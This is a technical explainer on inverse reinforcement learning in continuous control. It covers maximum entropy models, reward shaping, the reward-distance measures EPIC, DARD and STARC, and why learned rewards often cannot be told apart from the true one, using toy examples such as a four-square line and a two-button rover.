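# Inverse reinforcement learning in continuous control: why learned rewards often differ from the true reward

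## Inverse reinforcement learning and the maximum entropy model

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from demonstrations of behaviour, assuming that the demonstrator did well, or nearly as well as possible, under that reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high reward. Control engineers call IRL inverse optimal control. According to lecture slides from McGill University (2024), Kalman posed the problem in 1964 and solved it for systems with a single input, and Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the first version for the kind of decision problem used in reinforcement learning in 2000.

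In continuous control, a robot's joints can take any angle and its motors any torque within their limits. IRL methods for these problems often produce a controller that moves like the expert but return a reward that differs from the one the expert was maximising. A new controller trained on that reward may fail.

### States, actions, rewards

The Walker, used in many benchmark papers, is a simulated two-legged robot that can move only in a vertical plane. Its *state* s is 17 numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of six joints, and nine velocities. Its *action* a is six numbers, one torque per joint. The *dynamics* are the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state, s′. In a physics simulator, this rule is usually deterministic. On a real robot, the feet slip and the gears have play, so the dynamics are a probability distribution over next states.

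A *policy* π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and running it from a starting state produces a *trajectory* τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …). The *reward* r(s, a) is a number attached to each step. Walker's standard reward is its forward speed plus a constant bonus for staying upright, less a penalty for large torques. Adding up the rewards along a trajectory gives the *return*:

R(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)

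The *discount* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. Reinforcement learning searches for such a policy by trial and error: running the robot, recording the rewards and adjusting the policy towards actions that led to more reward.

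In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell define the task of IRL as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The *true reward* is the one the expert was optimising. *Imitation* means producing a policy that behaves like the expert, whatever reward the method learns.

### Why anyone wants the reward

Behaviour cloning is simpler than inverse reinforcement learning for someone who only needs a robot that walks like the expert. It treats the expert's action in each demonstrated state as correct and fits a function from states to actions, without using a reward.

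The reason to learn a reward instead of just cloning the expert is that a reward should carry over to conditions the expert never met. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give the example of a robot that learns from expert routes how to cross a city quickly. Cloning may teach it to turn right at a particular intersection, which doesn't help at intersections where the expert never drove. IRL might learn that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and that preference applies to any street map. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, make the general claim that the reward, more than the policy, is the most "succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task. In Walker, a policy tuned to strong motors sends the wrong torques once a knee weakens, but "go forward, stay up, spare the motors"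 is still the right objective, and reinforcement learning can find a new gait for it.

A second use of IRL, less related to engineering, is inferring an agent's intentions. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) lists this as a reason to prefer IRL to direct imitation, along with re-optimising a reward in a new environment. Ng and Russell also wanted to find out what reward a natural system is optimising.

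Both uses require more of a learned reward than imitation does. A reward that could only reproduce the demonstrated gait would be good enough for imitation, but it would be useless for the robot with the weak knee and would mislead anyone who took it as a description of the expert's goal.

### The maximum entropy model

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how rewards produce behaviour. Assuming that the expert is optimal works poorly. The assumption is too permissive, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal and so fits any data. It is also too strict, because a single mistake by the expert may rule out every reward worth considering.

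Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with a probability model. They took the reward to be a weighted sum of known features of the state, with weights θ, and required the model to match the expert's average feature totals (miles of motorway, number of left turns). Many distributions over trajectories meet that requirement. They chose the one with the highest entropy, which is the one that commits itself to nothing beyond the match. When the dynamics are deterministic, that distribution has a simple form for every trajectory the dynamics allow:

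p(τ | θ) = exp(R(τ; θ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = ∫ exp(R(τ; θ)) dτ

Here R(τ; θ) is the return under the candidate reward, and Z(θ) is the *normalising constant*, also called the partition function. Z(θ) is the sum of the exponentiated returns of all possible trajectories, and dividing by it makes the probabilities total one.

Under this model, two trajectories with equal returns are equally probable, and one extra unit of return makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. Every feasible trajectory has a nonzero probability, so a mistake in the demonstrations is unlikely but not impossible. Scaling the reward changes the predicted behavior, although it would not change the behavior of an optimal expert. Doubling every reward squares the ratio between any two trajectories' probabilities, which describes a more consistent expert.

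### Fitting the reward

Maximum likelihood picks the θ that makes the demonstrations most probable. Taking the logarithm of the formula and averaging over the expert's trajectories gives

L(θ) = E_expert[R(τ; θ)] − log Z(θ)

Without log Z the problem would be trivial and useless, since one could raise the reward everywhere and the score would rise with it. The normalising constant charges for that. A reward scores well only if it is high where the expert goes *compared with everywhere else the expert could have gone*. Differentiating log Z with respect to θ shows how the charge works:

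∇ log Z(θ) = (1 / Z(θ)) ∫ exp(R(τ; θ)) ∇R(τ; θ) dτ

= ∫ p(τ | θ) ∇R(τ; θ) dτ = E_model[∇R(τ; θ)]

The factor exp(R)/Z inside the integral is just the model's own probability, so the derivative is an average over trajectories that the model would generate. The gradient of the likelihood is therefore

∇L(θ) = E_expert[∇R(τ; θ)] − E_model[∇R(τ; θ)]

Each gradient step raises the reward along the expert's trajectories and lowers it along the model's. Suppose the current reward for Walker gives too much weight to time in the air. The model's trajectories then contain more hopping than the expert's, so their average time in the air is higher and the next step lowers that weight. The weights stop changing once the model's feature averages match the expert's.

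With a linear reward, ∇R is the vector of feature totals, so agreement means that the model and the expert have the same totals. Ziebart and colleagues point out that the learner then does as well as the expert under the true reward, whatever its weights, provided that reward is linear in the same features. This is a strong guarantee about behaviour, but it does not require the fitted θ to resemble the expert's weights.

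Their experiment also tested prediction. They collected over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and fitted costs for 22 road features on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. On 7,403 withheld trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route on average. An earlier IRL method that separates the expert from alternatives by a margin reached 75.3%, and predicting the fastest route reached 72.4%. Nobody knew the drivers' true costs, so the experiment could not test whether the fitted costs were right.

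The derivation of the gradient does not require the reward to be linear in the features, and *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) replaced the weighted features with a neural network, which removes the need to choose features by hand. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the original justification by feature matching no longer holds when the reward is non-linear, although the likelihood can still be maximised and the method seems to work in practice.

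The average over the model's trajectories is much harder to compute than the average over the expert's, which needs only the demonstrations. It requires samples from p(τ | θ), and those depend on Z. Gleave and Toyer show that, for a fixed starting state, log Z equals the highest attainable sum of expected return and policy entropy. Computing Z therefore means solving a new reinforcement learning problem each time θ changes. This is manageable on a road map, where an algorithm can work backwards through a finite list of segments. Walker has continuous states, and a 1,000-step episode with six torques per step makes Z an integral over 6,000 action coordinates. Methods for continuous control have to estimate Z, and errors in the estimate directly affect the learned reward.

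### When the dynamics are random

The formula for p(τ | θ) assumes that the expert's choices alone determine the trajectory. For random dynamics, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied the formula by the probability of each transition in the trajectory, as an approximation for cases where chance has little effect on behaviour.

Gleave and Toyer give an example, simplified from Ziebart's thesis, of how the approximate formula can fail when outcomes are random. An agent can take a safe path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise lands on a state worth −100. Before discounting, the shortcut's expected value is −49.5. The approximate formula, however, scores the successful trajectory separately and subtracts only log 2 (about 0.69) because it happens half the time. If the discount is steep enough, the formula favours the shortcut, as though the agent could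 choose the good outcome. Given demonstrations of a sensible expert taking the safe path, an IRL algorithm that used this formula might well infer a reward along that path that doesn't exist.

The *maximum causal entropy* model, which Ziebart developed in 2010, repairs this by counting only the randomness in the expert's own choices, each conditioned on what the expert knows at the time. It defines a policy through three equations:

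Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log ∫ exp(Q(s, a)) da

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Q is the value of taking action a now and continuing under the same policy, and V is the value of being in state s. In standard reinforcement learning, V would be the maximum of Q over actions. Here it is a smooth version of that maximum, so an action's probability grows exponentially with its Q value, but even the best action is not certain to be chosen. Q includes an expectation over the next state s′, so bad outcomes are weighted by their true probability and the shortcut's value reflects its actual risk.

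The likelihood gradient is still the expert's average minus the model's. Gleave and Toyer's derivation requires the transitions in the demonstrations to occur at their true frequencies, which a small set of demonstrations will satisfy only roughly. With deterministic dynamics, a fixed starting state and no discounting, the causal model reduces exactly to p(τ | θ) = exp(R)/Z, which is why work in deterministic simulators can use this simpler formula.

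### Shaping

One way of altering a reward comes up constantly in this literature. Choose any function Φ of the state and replace r by

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is *shaping*: each step now also pays the discounted change in Φ. If Φ is ten times the height of Walker's torso, the new reward pays the robot for rising and charges it for sinking. Plotted step by step, it could look like a reward for bouncing. Over a whole trajectory the additions cancel:

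Σₜ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + …

= γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The intermediate terms cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The last term, γᵀΦ(s_T), goes to zero as the trajectory grows longer if Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, and it is exactly zero if Φ is zero where the episode ends. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which no action can affect. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping always preserves the set of optimal policies, the result that *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) starts from. Gleave and Toyer prove that shaping also preserves the maximum causal entropy policy.

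In the deterministic formula, shaping multiplies exp(R) by the same constant for every trajectory from a given start. Z is multiplied by that constant too, so the probabilities don't change. The demonstrations are therefore exactly as likely under r̂ as under r, and the likelihood gives no basis for preferring one over the other. This is one of several such ambiguities in IRL.

### The usual experiment

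Most of the evidence on IRL in continuous control comes from MuJoCo, a physics simulator for jointed bodies in contact with the ground. In the standard procedure, which Fu and colleagues describe, the experimenter trains an expert policy by reinforcement learning on a known reward, records its trajectories, and gives them to the IRL algorithm without the reward. Four bodies appear repeatedly in these experiments, and the standard task for each is to move forward quickly.

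| Task | Body | Numbers in the state | Numbers in the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | One leg, moving in a plane | 11 | 3 |
| Walker | Two legs, moving in a plane | 17 | 6 |
| HalfCheetah | Front and hind leg, moving in a plane | 17 | 6 |
| Ant | Four legs, moving in three dimensions | 27, or over 100 in versions that include contact forces | 8 |

In this set-up, the experimenter knows the true reward and can compare the learned reward against it, which is usually impossible with human demonstrators. The conditions are also about as favorable to IRL as possible. The expert was trained on the same reward that the algorithm is trying to recover, demonstrations are easy to collect, and the dynamics are deterministic apart from small variations in the starting pose. A method that fails here is unlikely to recover a person's reward, but success here is much weaker evidence that the method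 would work on people.

A task's design can also reveal information about the true reward. Hopper's episodes end when the robot falls, and Gleave and Toyer cite a finding by Kostrikov and colleagues that a fixed positive reward on every step until the end, with zero afterwards, is enough to produce seemingly competent behaviour. The robot collects more reward the longer it stays up. Many implementations treat the reward after a fall as exactly zero, and some network designs can output only positive rewards before it. An algorithm with both features can appear to solve Hopper whatever reward it has learned. Gleave and Toyer recommend comparing algorithms on episodes of fixed length. The standard version of HalfCheetah already works that way, because falling doesn't end the episode.

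## What it means to recover a reward, and how it is measured

Papers on IRL use the phrase "recovers the reward" for several different results. Some of these results concern only the policy that came out of training, and others concern the reward function itself. Five claims cover most of what authors mean, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Imitation | The policy that trained alongside the reward behaves like the expert. |
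| Retraining | A fresh policy, trained on the frozen reward in the same environment, earns a high return under the true reward. |
| Transfer | A fresh policy does so after the dynamics or layout have changed. |
| Ranking | In the given environment, the learned reward puts all policies in the same order as the true reward. |
| Equality | The learned reward is the true reward times a positive number, plus a constant. |

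McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, call the policy that trains alongside the reward the *sampler* and the fresh policy the *relearner*. They studied rewards learned from preferences between pairs of trajectory segments rather than from demonstrations, but the same distinction applies to IRL. In their view, a method whose reward works only for the sampler learns a policy, using the reward as a training aid, rather than a reward function.

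### A four-state example

Four squares lie in a line: Ditch, Start, Path, Goal. An agent begins at Start and makes four moves, each left or right. If it moves against either end, it stays where it is. After each move, it receives the reward of the square it lands on, without discounting. There are 16 possible plans. The expert always goes right, landing on Path once and on Goal three times.

| | True reward | Rescaled reward | Patchy reward |
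|---|---|---|---|
| Ditch | 0 | −3 | 6 |
| Start | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Path | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Goal | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| *Return of always going right* | 13 | 14 | 13 |
| *Return of always going left* | 0 | −12 | 24 |

The rescaled reward is twice the true reward minus 3. It looks quite different, since three of the four squares now carry a penalty, but every plan's return is twice its true return minus 12. The 16 plans therefore stay in the same order, and any competent learner ends up going right.

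The patchy reward is wrong only on the Ditch, the one square the expert avoids, and it still allows imitation. Suppose that by the end of training the sampler goes left from Start only once in 10,000 episodes. A batch of 100 episodes then has about a 1% chance of including a visit to the Ditch. Nearly every update uses only episodes where the patchy reward and the true reward agree, so the sampler keeps going right and earns the expert's 13.

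A new learner moves at random at first, so half of its first moves land in the Ditch. Under the patchy reward, the eight plans that begin with a left move return 15.1 on average, compared with 8.4 for the eight that begin with a right move. The first updates therefore push it toward moving left, and it settles in the Ditch with a learned return of 24 and a true return of 0.

Not every error off the expert's path does this damage. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2024) proves a guarantee for finite environments under two conditions. The learned and true rewards must give nearly the same values along some near-optimal policy, and the learned reward must not exceed the true one anywhere. A new policy that does well on the learned reward then also does well on the true reward. Its loss is at most ε + ε′ + 2ε̄, where ε is the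 gap in values, ε′ is how far the new policy falls short of the best on the learned reward, and ε̄ is how far the near-optimal policy falls short on the true one.

The patchy reward meets the first condition exactly but fails the second at the Ditch. A value of −6 there would have been an equally large error, but a fresh learner would still have gone right. Overestimates are the errors to worry about when retraining in the same environment. McKinney and colleagues found such errors in a two-room gridworld, where samplers stayed in one room and the reward networks sometimes gave spuriously high values in the other.

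If the maximum entropy likelihood could be computed exactly, it would favour the true reward over the patchy one. Under the true reward, the model gives the expert's plan a probability of about 91%. Under the patchy reward, the probability is about 1 in 60,000, because the always-left plan's exp(24) makes up nearly all of the normalising constant. But if the method estimates that constant from the sampler's episodes, and none of them enter the Ditch, the two rewards have identical estimated likelihoods, because they agree on all six plans that avoid the Ditch.

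### Which claims follow from which

Equality implies ranking, retraining and transfer if two conditions hold. First, reinforcement learning must find a good policy for the reward, which retraining and transfer always assume. Second, episodes must have a fixed length, or run forever with discounting. If an episode can end early, adding a constant to the reward can change which policy is best, because subtracting enough from every step makes it worthwhile to end the episode as soon as possible.

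If a learned reward ranks all policies as the true reward does, retraining on it also succeeds, since the best policy under the learned reward is also the best under the true one. The two rewards can still differ. According to a theorem used in *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), with finitely many states and actions and a discounted return, two rewards rank all policies alike if and only if they differ only by shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and *S′-redistribution*, which changes the rewards for individual next states but keeps their average for each state and action. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 10 for one and 0 for the other is equivalent to a reward of 5 for both.

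S′-redistribution also allows any reward on transitions that cannot happen, which is why ranking does not imply transfer. A bonus of 1,000 for jumping directly from Start to the Ditch's far side would have no effect until someone changed the layout to make the jump possible.

Passing the retraining test does not imply transfer either. If the patchy reward at the Ditch is changed from 6 to 2, always going left returns 8, less than the 13 for going right, so a fresh learner succeeds. If a wall is then put between Path and Goal, the best true return is 4, from staying on Path, but the learned reward still offers 8 in the Ditch. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point with a user who prefers A to B to C and a learned reward that swaps B and C. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the outcome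 the user likes least.

Less obviously, a reward can pass a transfer test and fail the retraining test. If the new layout walls off the Ditch, the original patchy reward works perfectly, so how demanding a transfer test is depends on what it changes. Passing the retraining test also doesn't strictly imply imitation, because a fresh policy may earn the expert's return by a different route. Apart from equality at the top and ranking's link to retraining, the five claims are less strictly ordered than they seem, and a paper that establishes one of them has not necessarily established those listed above it.

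There is a general way to put the question. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write f(R) for the data that a reward R would produce in unlimited supply, and g(R) for whatever someone wants to compute from the reward, such as an optimal policy in a new building. The data are sufficient for that use when

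f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every pair of rewards. So the same demonstrations can be enough to recover a reward for one purpose and not for another.

### Measuring by returns

Experimenters test imitation, retraining and transfer by running a policy and adding up its true reward. The tests differ only in which policy they run and where. The total is easy to interpret, but it can misrepresent the quality of the learned reward. Gleave and colleagues point out that a good reward can score badly because the reinforcement learning algorithm failed to optimise it. The test can also miss errors in a reward if they don't matter in the one environment tested. Testing is slow too, because each reward needs at least one full training run, and usually several, since results vary with the random seed.

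Another method takes less computation because it requires no training. Researchers collect a set of trajectories, compute each one's return under both rewards, and report the correlation. The result depends heavily on which trajectories they choose. In the four-square example, the patchy and true returns have a correlation of exactly 1 over the six plans that avoid the Ditch, so a researcher who compared returns only on expert-like trajectories would report perfect recovery. Over all 16 plans, the correlation is −0.32.

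Shaping causes a different problem because it adds −Φ(s₀) to the return, which is constant only if every episode starts in the same state. With random starting states, shaping can lower the correlation between two equivalent rewards, or raise it between two unrelated ones by making the starting state dominate both returns. Gleave and colleagues converted return correlation into a distance from 0 to 1 and tested it on a simulated mass moving along a line. Two rewards that differed only by shaping were 0.56 apart.

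### EPIC

To avoid these problems, Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance between the reward functions themselves, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison or EPIC. It has two steps. The first removes any shaping by replacing each reward R with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters are states and actions drawn at random from chosen distributions, with S and S′ drawn independently from the same one. To see why this works, add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to R and write m for the average of Φ. The four terms on the right then change by

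[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + [γ²m − γΦ(s′)] + [Φ(s) − γm] + [γm − γ²m] = 0

A reward and any shaped copy of it therefore have the same C(R).

The second step draws transitions from a *coverage distribution*, computes the correlation ρ between the two processed rewards over those transitions, and converts it to a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Correlation doesn't depend on scale or constants, so D is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping, positive scaling or a constant. D is about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

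The EPIC distance between two rewards depends on the coverage distribution. In the four-square example, rewards depend only on the square where the agent lands, so EPIC's first step only subtracts a constant. If all four squares are equally common in the coverage distribution, the patchy reward's distance from the true reward is 0.63. The distance falls to 0.17 if the Ditch accounts for 1% of landings and the other three squares for 33% each, and to 0 if the Ditch is left out.

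Gleave and colleagues showed the same effect in PointMaze, a MuJoCo task in which a point has to travel round a wall to a goal. They built a reward named Mirage that equals the true reward everywhere except near one distant spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on transitions from an expert, the same as the true reward's estimated distance from itself, and 0.017 on transitions from random actions. The distance was large, at 0.397, only on transitions from a mixture of expert and random behaviour, which got round the wall and then wandered. A new policy trained on Mirage did very badly, consistent with the large distance on the mixture.

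EPIC distances varied less for ordinary learned rewards. Across the three coverage distributions, a reward fitted directly to the true reward's values was 0.03 to 0.04 from the true reward, and one learned from preferences was 0.06 to 0.10 away. The tests also included adversarial IRL, the method of Fu and colleagues, which trains the reward as part of a classifier. Its state-only version had a distance of 0.40 to 0.57, and its state-action version 0.78 to 0.93. Distances above 0.71 correspond to negative correlations, so by this measure the state-action reward was worse than an unrelated one. However, the policies trained alongside both adversarial IRL rewards reached the goal about as well as a policy trained on the true reward.

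There is also a theorem connecting the distance to behaviour. If one follows the best policy for reward B when the true reward is A, the loss in true return is at most

16 K ‖R_A‖₂ D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R_A‖₂ measures the size of the true reward and K how badly the coverage distribution under-represents transitions that either optimal policy makes. If the coverage distribution omits some of those transitions, no finite K exists and the theorem guarantees nothing. Even with K = 1 and γ = 0.99, the multiplier in front of ‖R_A‖₂D is 1,600, so the bound is informative only for very small distances. This form of the theorem applies to finite environments, and a version for continuous ones adds a smoothness assumption.

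### DARD and STARC

EPIC's first step pairs states at random, so it evaluates rewards on transitions that could never occur, such as a robot jumping across a room. That is deliberate, because the transition might become possible in another environment. But a neural network trained on real transitions can output almost anything for an impossible one. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, replaced the random next states with states predicted by a model of the dynamics. Their distance, DARD, computes

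C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

where S′ now follows from s and S″ from s′. The correlation step is the same as before.

"Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions" tests DARD on a task of steering between bouncing balls. One reward network, fitted to a shaped copy of the true reward, trained policies at least as good as those trained on the true reward. Measured on data from random actions, its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.69, nearly that of an unrelated reward, while its DARD distance was 0.03. In Reacher, a two-joint robot arm, EPIC placed a reward learned from preferences slightly closer to the true reward than the fitted reward (0.17 against 0.18), although policies trained on the preference reward earned a return of 33 and those trained on the fitted reward earned 82. DARD ranked the two correctly, at 0.064 for the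 preference reward and 0.050 for the fitted one, but the difference of 0.014 gave little indication that the preference reward would lead to less than half the return.

Wulfe and colleagues also report that DARD works poorly when all nearby transitions have similar rewards, because subtracting their average leaves mostly noise. Their example is robots with short time steps and smooth rewards, conditions that are found in much of continuous control. DARD also assumes that the dynamics stay the same, so a low distance is evidence about retraining under those dynamics but not about transfer to different ones.

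STARC, for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances built around the ranking claim. The version that Skalse and colleagues tested most starts by picking any fixed policy π, such as random actions, and computing

C(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s)

where V(s) is the expected return of π from state s. This is how much better it is to take action a, and then follow π, than to follow π from the beginning. It removes both shaping and S′-redistribution. Dividing the result by its overall size removes scale, and the STARC distance is the distance between the two standardised rewards.

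In finite environments, this distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues also prove bounds in both directions. A small distance guarantees that improving a policy under the learned reward can lower its true return by only a small fraction of the range between the best and worst true returns. A large distance guarantees that, for some pair of policies, switching from one to the other improves the learned return but causes a large loss of true return. EPIC has neither guarantee when the loss is measured as a fraction of that range. In 49,152 comparisons on small random environments, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for the comparable version of STARC.

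There is much less evidence from continuous environments. In the one test, again on Reacher, the measured distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, when the correct value is 0. The distance from the true reward was 1.26 for a reward with an extra, lesser target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated true reward. The order is right, but you couldn't tell from the 0.90 alone that the two rewards were equivalent. Skalse and colleagues attribute the excess to sampling noise. STARC also requires an estimate of V for each reward, and Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object that this can take about as much computation as the policy training that such distances were supposed to avoid.

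They focus on recorded data. In their eight-state example, all the rewards were shaped copies of a single constant reward, so EPIC's first step should always produce the same number. It did when every transition was recorded, but the results had a standard deviation of 2.8 when about a third of the transitions were missing, and 7.4 when 77% were. Their alternative, SRRD, adds further averages over the transitions that are present. Missing transitions matter most to someone who has a log of rewards but no function to query. A learned reward network will produce a value for any transition, though that value may be meaningless, as Wulfe and colleagues pointed out.

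### The argument from demonstrations to the true reward

None of these measurements is available when the expert is a person whose reward nobody knows. Anyone who then claims to have recovered the true reward is relying on an argument with four premises:

1. The expert fits the assumed model of behaviour, for instance the maximum entropy model.
2. The class of rewards under consideration contains the true reward and excludes its rivals, meaning other rewards that would produce the same behaviour but differ in ways that matter for the intended use.
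3. The demonstrations, and the samples that stand in for all other behaviour, cover the states that matter.
4. The optimiser finds the reward in the class that fits best.

If all four hold, the best-fitting reward is the true one, up to harmless changes and the error from having finitely many demonstrations.

Good imitation doesn't show that any of these premises holds. The patchy reward violates the coverage premise, but its sampler was perfect. An expert who wrongly believed that the Goal was closed would walk to Path and stay as close to it as possible, and an IRL method that assumed a well-informed expert could copy this exactly by learning that Path is the best square. If a reward class lets the reward depend on the next state, it includes rewards that differ from the true one only on impossible transitions. Policies trained on these rewards imitate the expert equally well, but some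 of the rewards will mislead a learner if the dynamics change so that those transitions become possible. An optimiser can also stop at a reward that is far from the best fit because the policy training beside it already matches the expert, which leaves no visible sign of the failure.

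## Rewards that demonstrations cannot tell apart

An algorithm with unlimited demonstrations, exact knowledge of the dynamics and a perfect optimiser could still return the wrong reward, because different rewards can produce exactly the same behaviour. The crudest example is the reward of zero everywhere, which fits any expert at all. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this problem degeneracy and characterised all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. Zhao and colleagues restate the result for episodes of fixed length. With discounting, the rewards have the form

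r(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] − A(s, a)

V can be any function of the state. A must be zero for actions the expert takes and can be any non-negative number for other actions. V(s) is then the expert's value in state s, and A(s, a) is the loss from taking action a once before returning to the expert's policy. Setting V and A to zero gives the zero reward.

Suppose there are n states and k actions, and the expert always takes the same action in a given state. The reward consists of nk numbers. The formula also has nk free values, n in V and n(k − 1) in A. So even unlimited demonstrations from a perfect expert impose only inequalities on the reward and do not reduce the number of dimensions in which it can vary.

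Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward that best separates the expert's policy from the alternatives. One version, in lecture slides by Martin, maximises the gap between the best and second-best action in each state. This eliminates the zero reward, but there is no reason to think the expert's own reward has large gaps. For example, the gap is small when a driver chooses between two almost equally good routes.

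### One free number per state

The maximum entropy model gets more out of the same expert because it treats suboptimal actions as information. If the expert takes one action four times as often as another, their Q values differ by log 4. Taking the logarithm of π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)) and substituting the definition of Q gives

log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s)

With enough data, one can estimate the left-hand side as accurately as one likes, and the dynamics too. V remains unknown, since it depends on the reward that the algorithm is trying to find. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that behaviour puts no constraint on V at all. For any function v of the state, the reward

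r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

has π as its maximum entropy policy and v as its value function, and no other reward has both.

Adding γE[v(s′)] to this reward gives log π(a | s) + v(s), which is the Q value if v is the value function. Exponentiating this, summing over actions and taking the logarithm gives v(s), because the probabilities sum to one. So v satisfies the equation that defines the value function, and since that equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, v is the value function.

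In a finite problem with n states and k actions, the policy determines n(k − 1) of the reward's nk numbers, because the k action probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves n free numbers, one for each state. Any two rewards that fit the same policy differ only by a shaping term, averaged over the next state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits this result to Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 work in econometrics and to Cao and colleagues, so economists had a version of it long before deep IRL.

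Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows how strongly the expert values entropy. If the observer doesn't know this, the log π term has an unknown multiplier and the reward's scale is ambiguous too.

Shaping a reward doesn't change how it ranks policies in a given environment. Under this model, unlimited demonstrations are therefore enough to establish that the learned reward ranks policies there in the same order as the true reward, but not that it will transfer to other environments. Demonstrations from a perfectly optimal expert don't establish the ranking, even in unlimited number.

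A compatible reward may contain no information beyond the expert's policy. Setting v = 0, for example, gives r(s, a) = log π(a | s), which is higher for actions the expert took more often. Under this reward, V = 0 solves the value equation whatever the dynamics are, so a maximum entropy learner trained on it in a new environment will reproduce the old policy exactly, even if the old actions no longer work there. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that IRL restricted to rewards of this kind is equivalent to behaviour cloning by maximum likelihood. Such a reward passes the retraining test but has none of the advantages over cloning that motivated learning a reward.

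### A rover with two buttons

A solar-powered rover is in one of two places, Shade or Sun, and has two buttons. Hold keeps it where it is, and Go takes it to the other place. The discount factor is 0.9. The true reward is 1.54 for each step that begins in the Sun and 0 for each step that begins in the Shade, whichever button is pressed. With this reward, a maximum entropy expert presses the button that leads to the Sun 80% of the time from either place, so the rover spends 80% of its time in the Sun.

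Three of the rewards that fit this behaviour exactly are:

| | v(Shade) | v(Sun) | Hold in Shade | Go in Shade | Hold in Sun | Go in Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 16.09 | 17.63 | 0 | 0 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| Log-probability | 0 | 0 | −1.61 | −0.22 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| Tilted reward | 10 | 0 | −0.61 | 9.78 | −0.22 | −10.61 |

A learner given the tilted reward acts just as the expert does, even though that reward seems to favor leaving the Shade and to place no value on being in the Sun. In the Shade, Hold is worth −0.61 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.39, and Go is worth 9.78 + 0.9 × 0 = 9.78. The difference is 1.39, or log 4, so the learner presses Go four times as often as Hold. In the Sun, Hold is worth −0.22 and Go is worth −10.61 + 9 = −1.61. The difference is again 1.39, so the learner presses Hold four times as often as Go.

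All three rewards pass the retraining test. Suppose a repair crosses the wires, so that Hold moves the rover and Go keeps it where it is. A learner trained on the true reward switches buttons and still spends 80% of its time in the Sun. One trained on the log-probability reward presses the same buttons as before and spends 20% of its time in the Sun. The tilted reward still gives 9.78 for pressing Go in the Shade, which now keeps the rover there, so a learner trained on it stays in the Shade almost all the time.

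Under the criterion of Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, the demonstrations are therefore enough to train a policy with the original wiring but not with the wires crossed. The ambiguity is harmless unless someone uses the reward in an environment with different dynamics.

The same reasoning can justify a weaker goal than recovering the true reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies games in which one player responds to another. It looks for a reward that leads to approximately the same best responses as the true reward, though even this can be impossible.

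### From free numbers to a free function

In a continuous space, v is a function, and there are far more ways to vary it. Even a coarse grid with ten values for each of Walker's 17 coordinates would have 10¹⁷ cells, and v could be set independently in each one.

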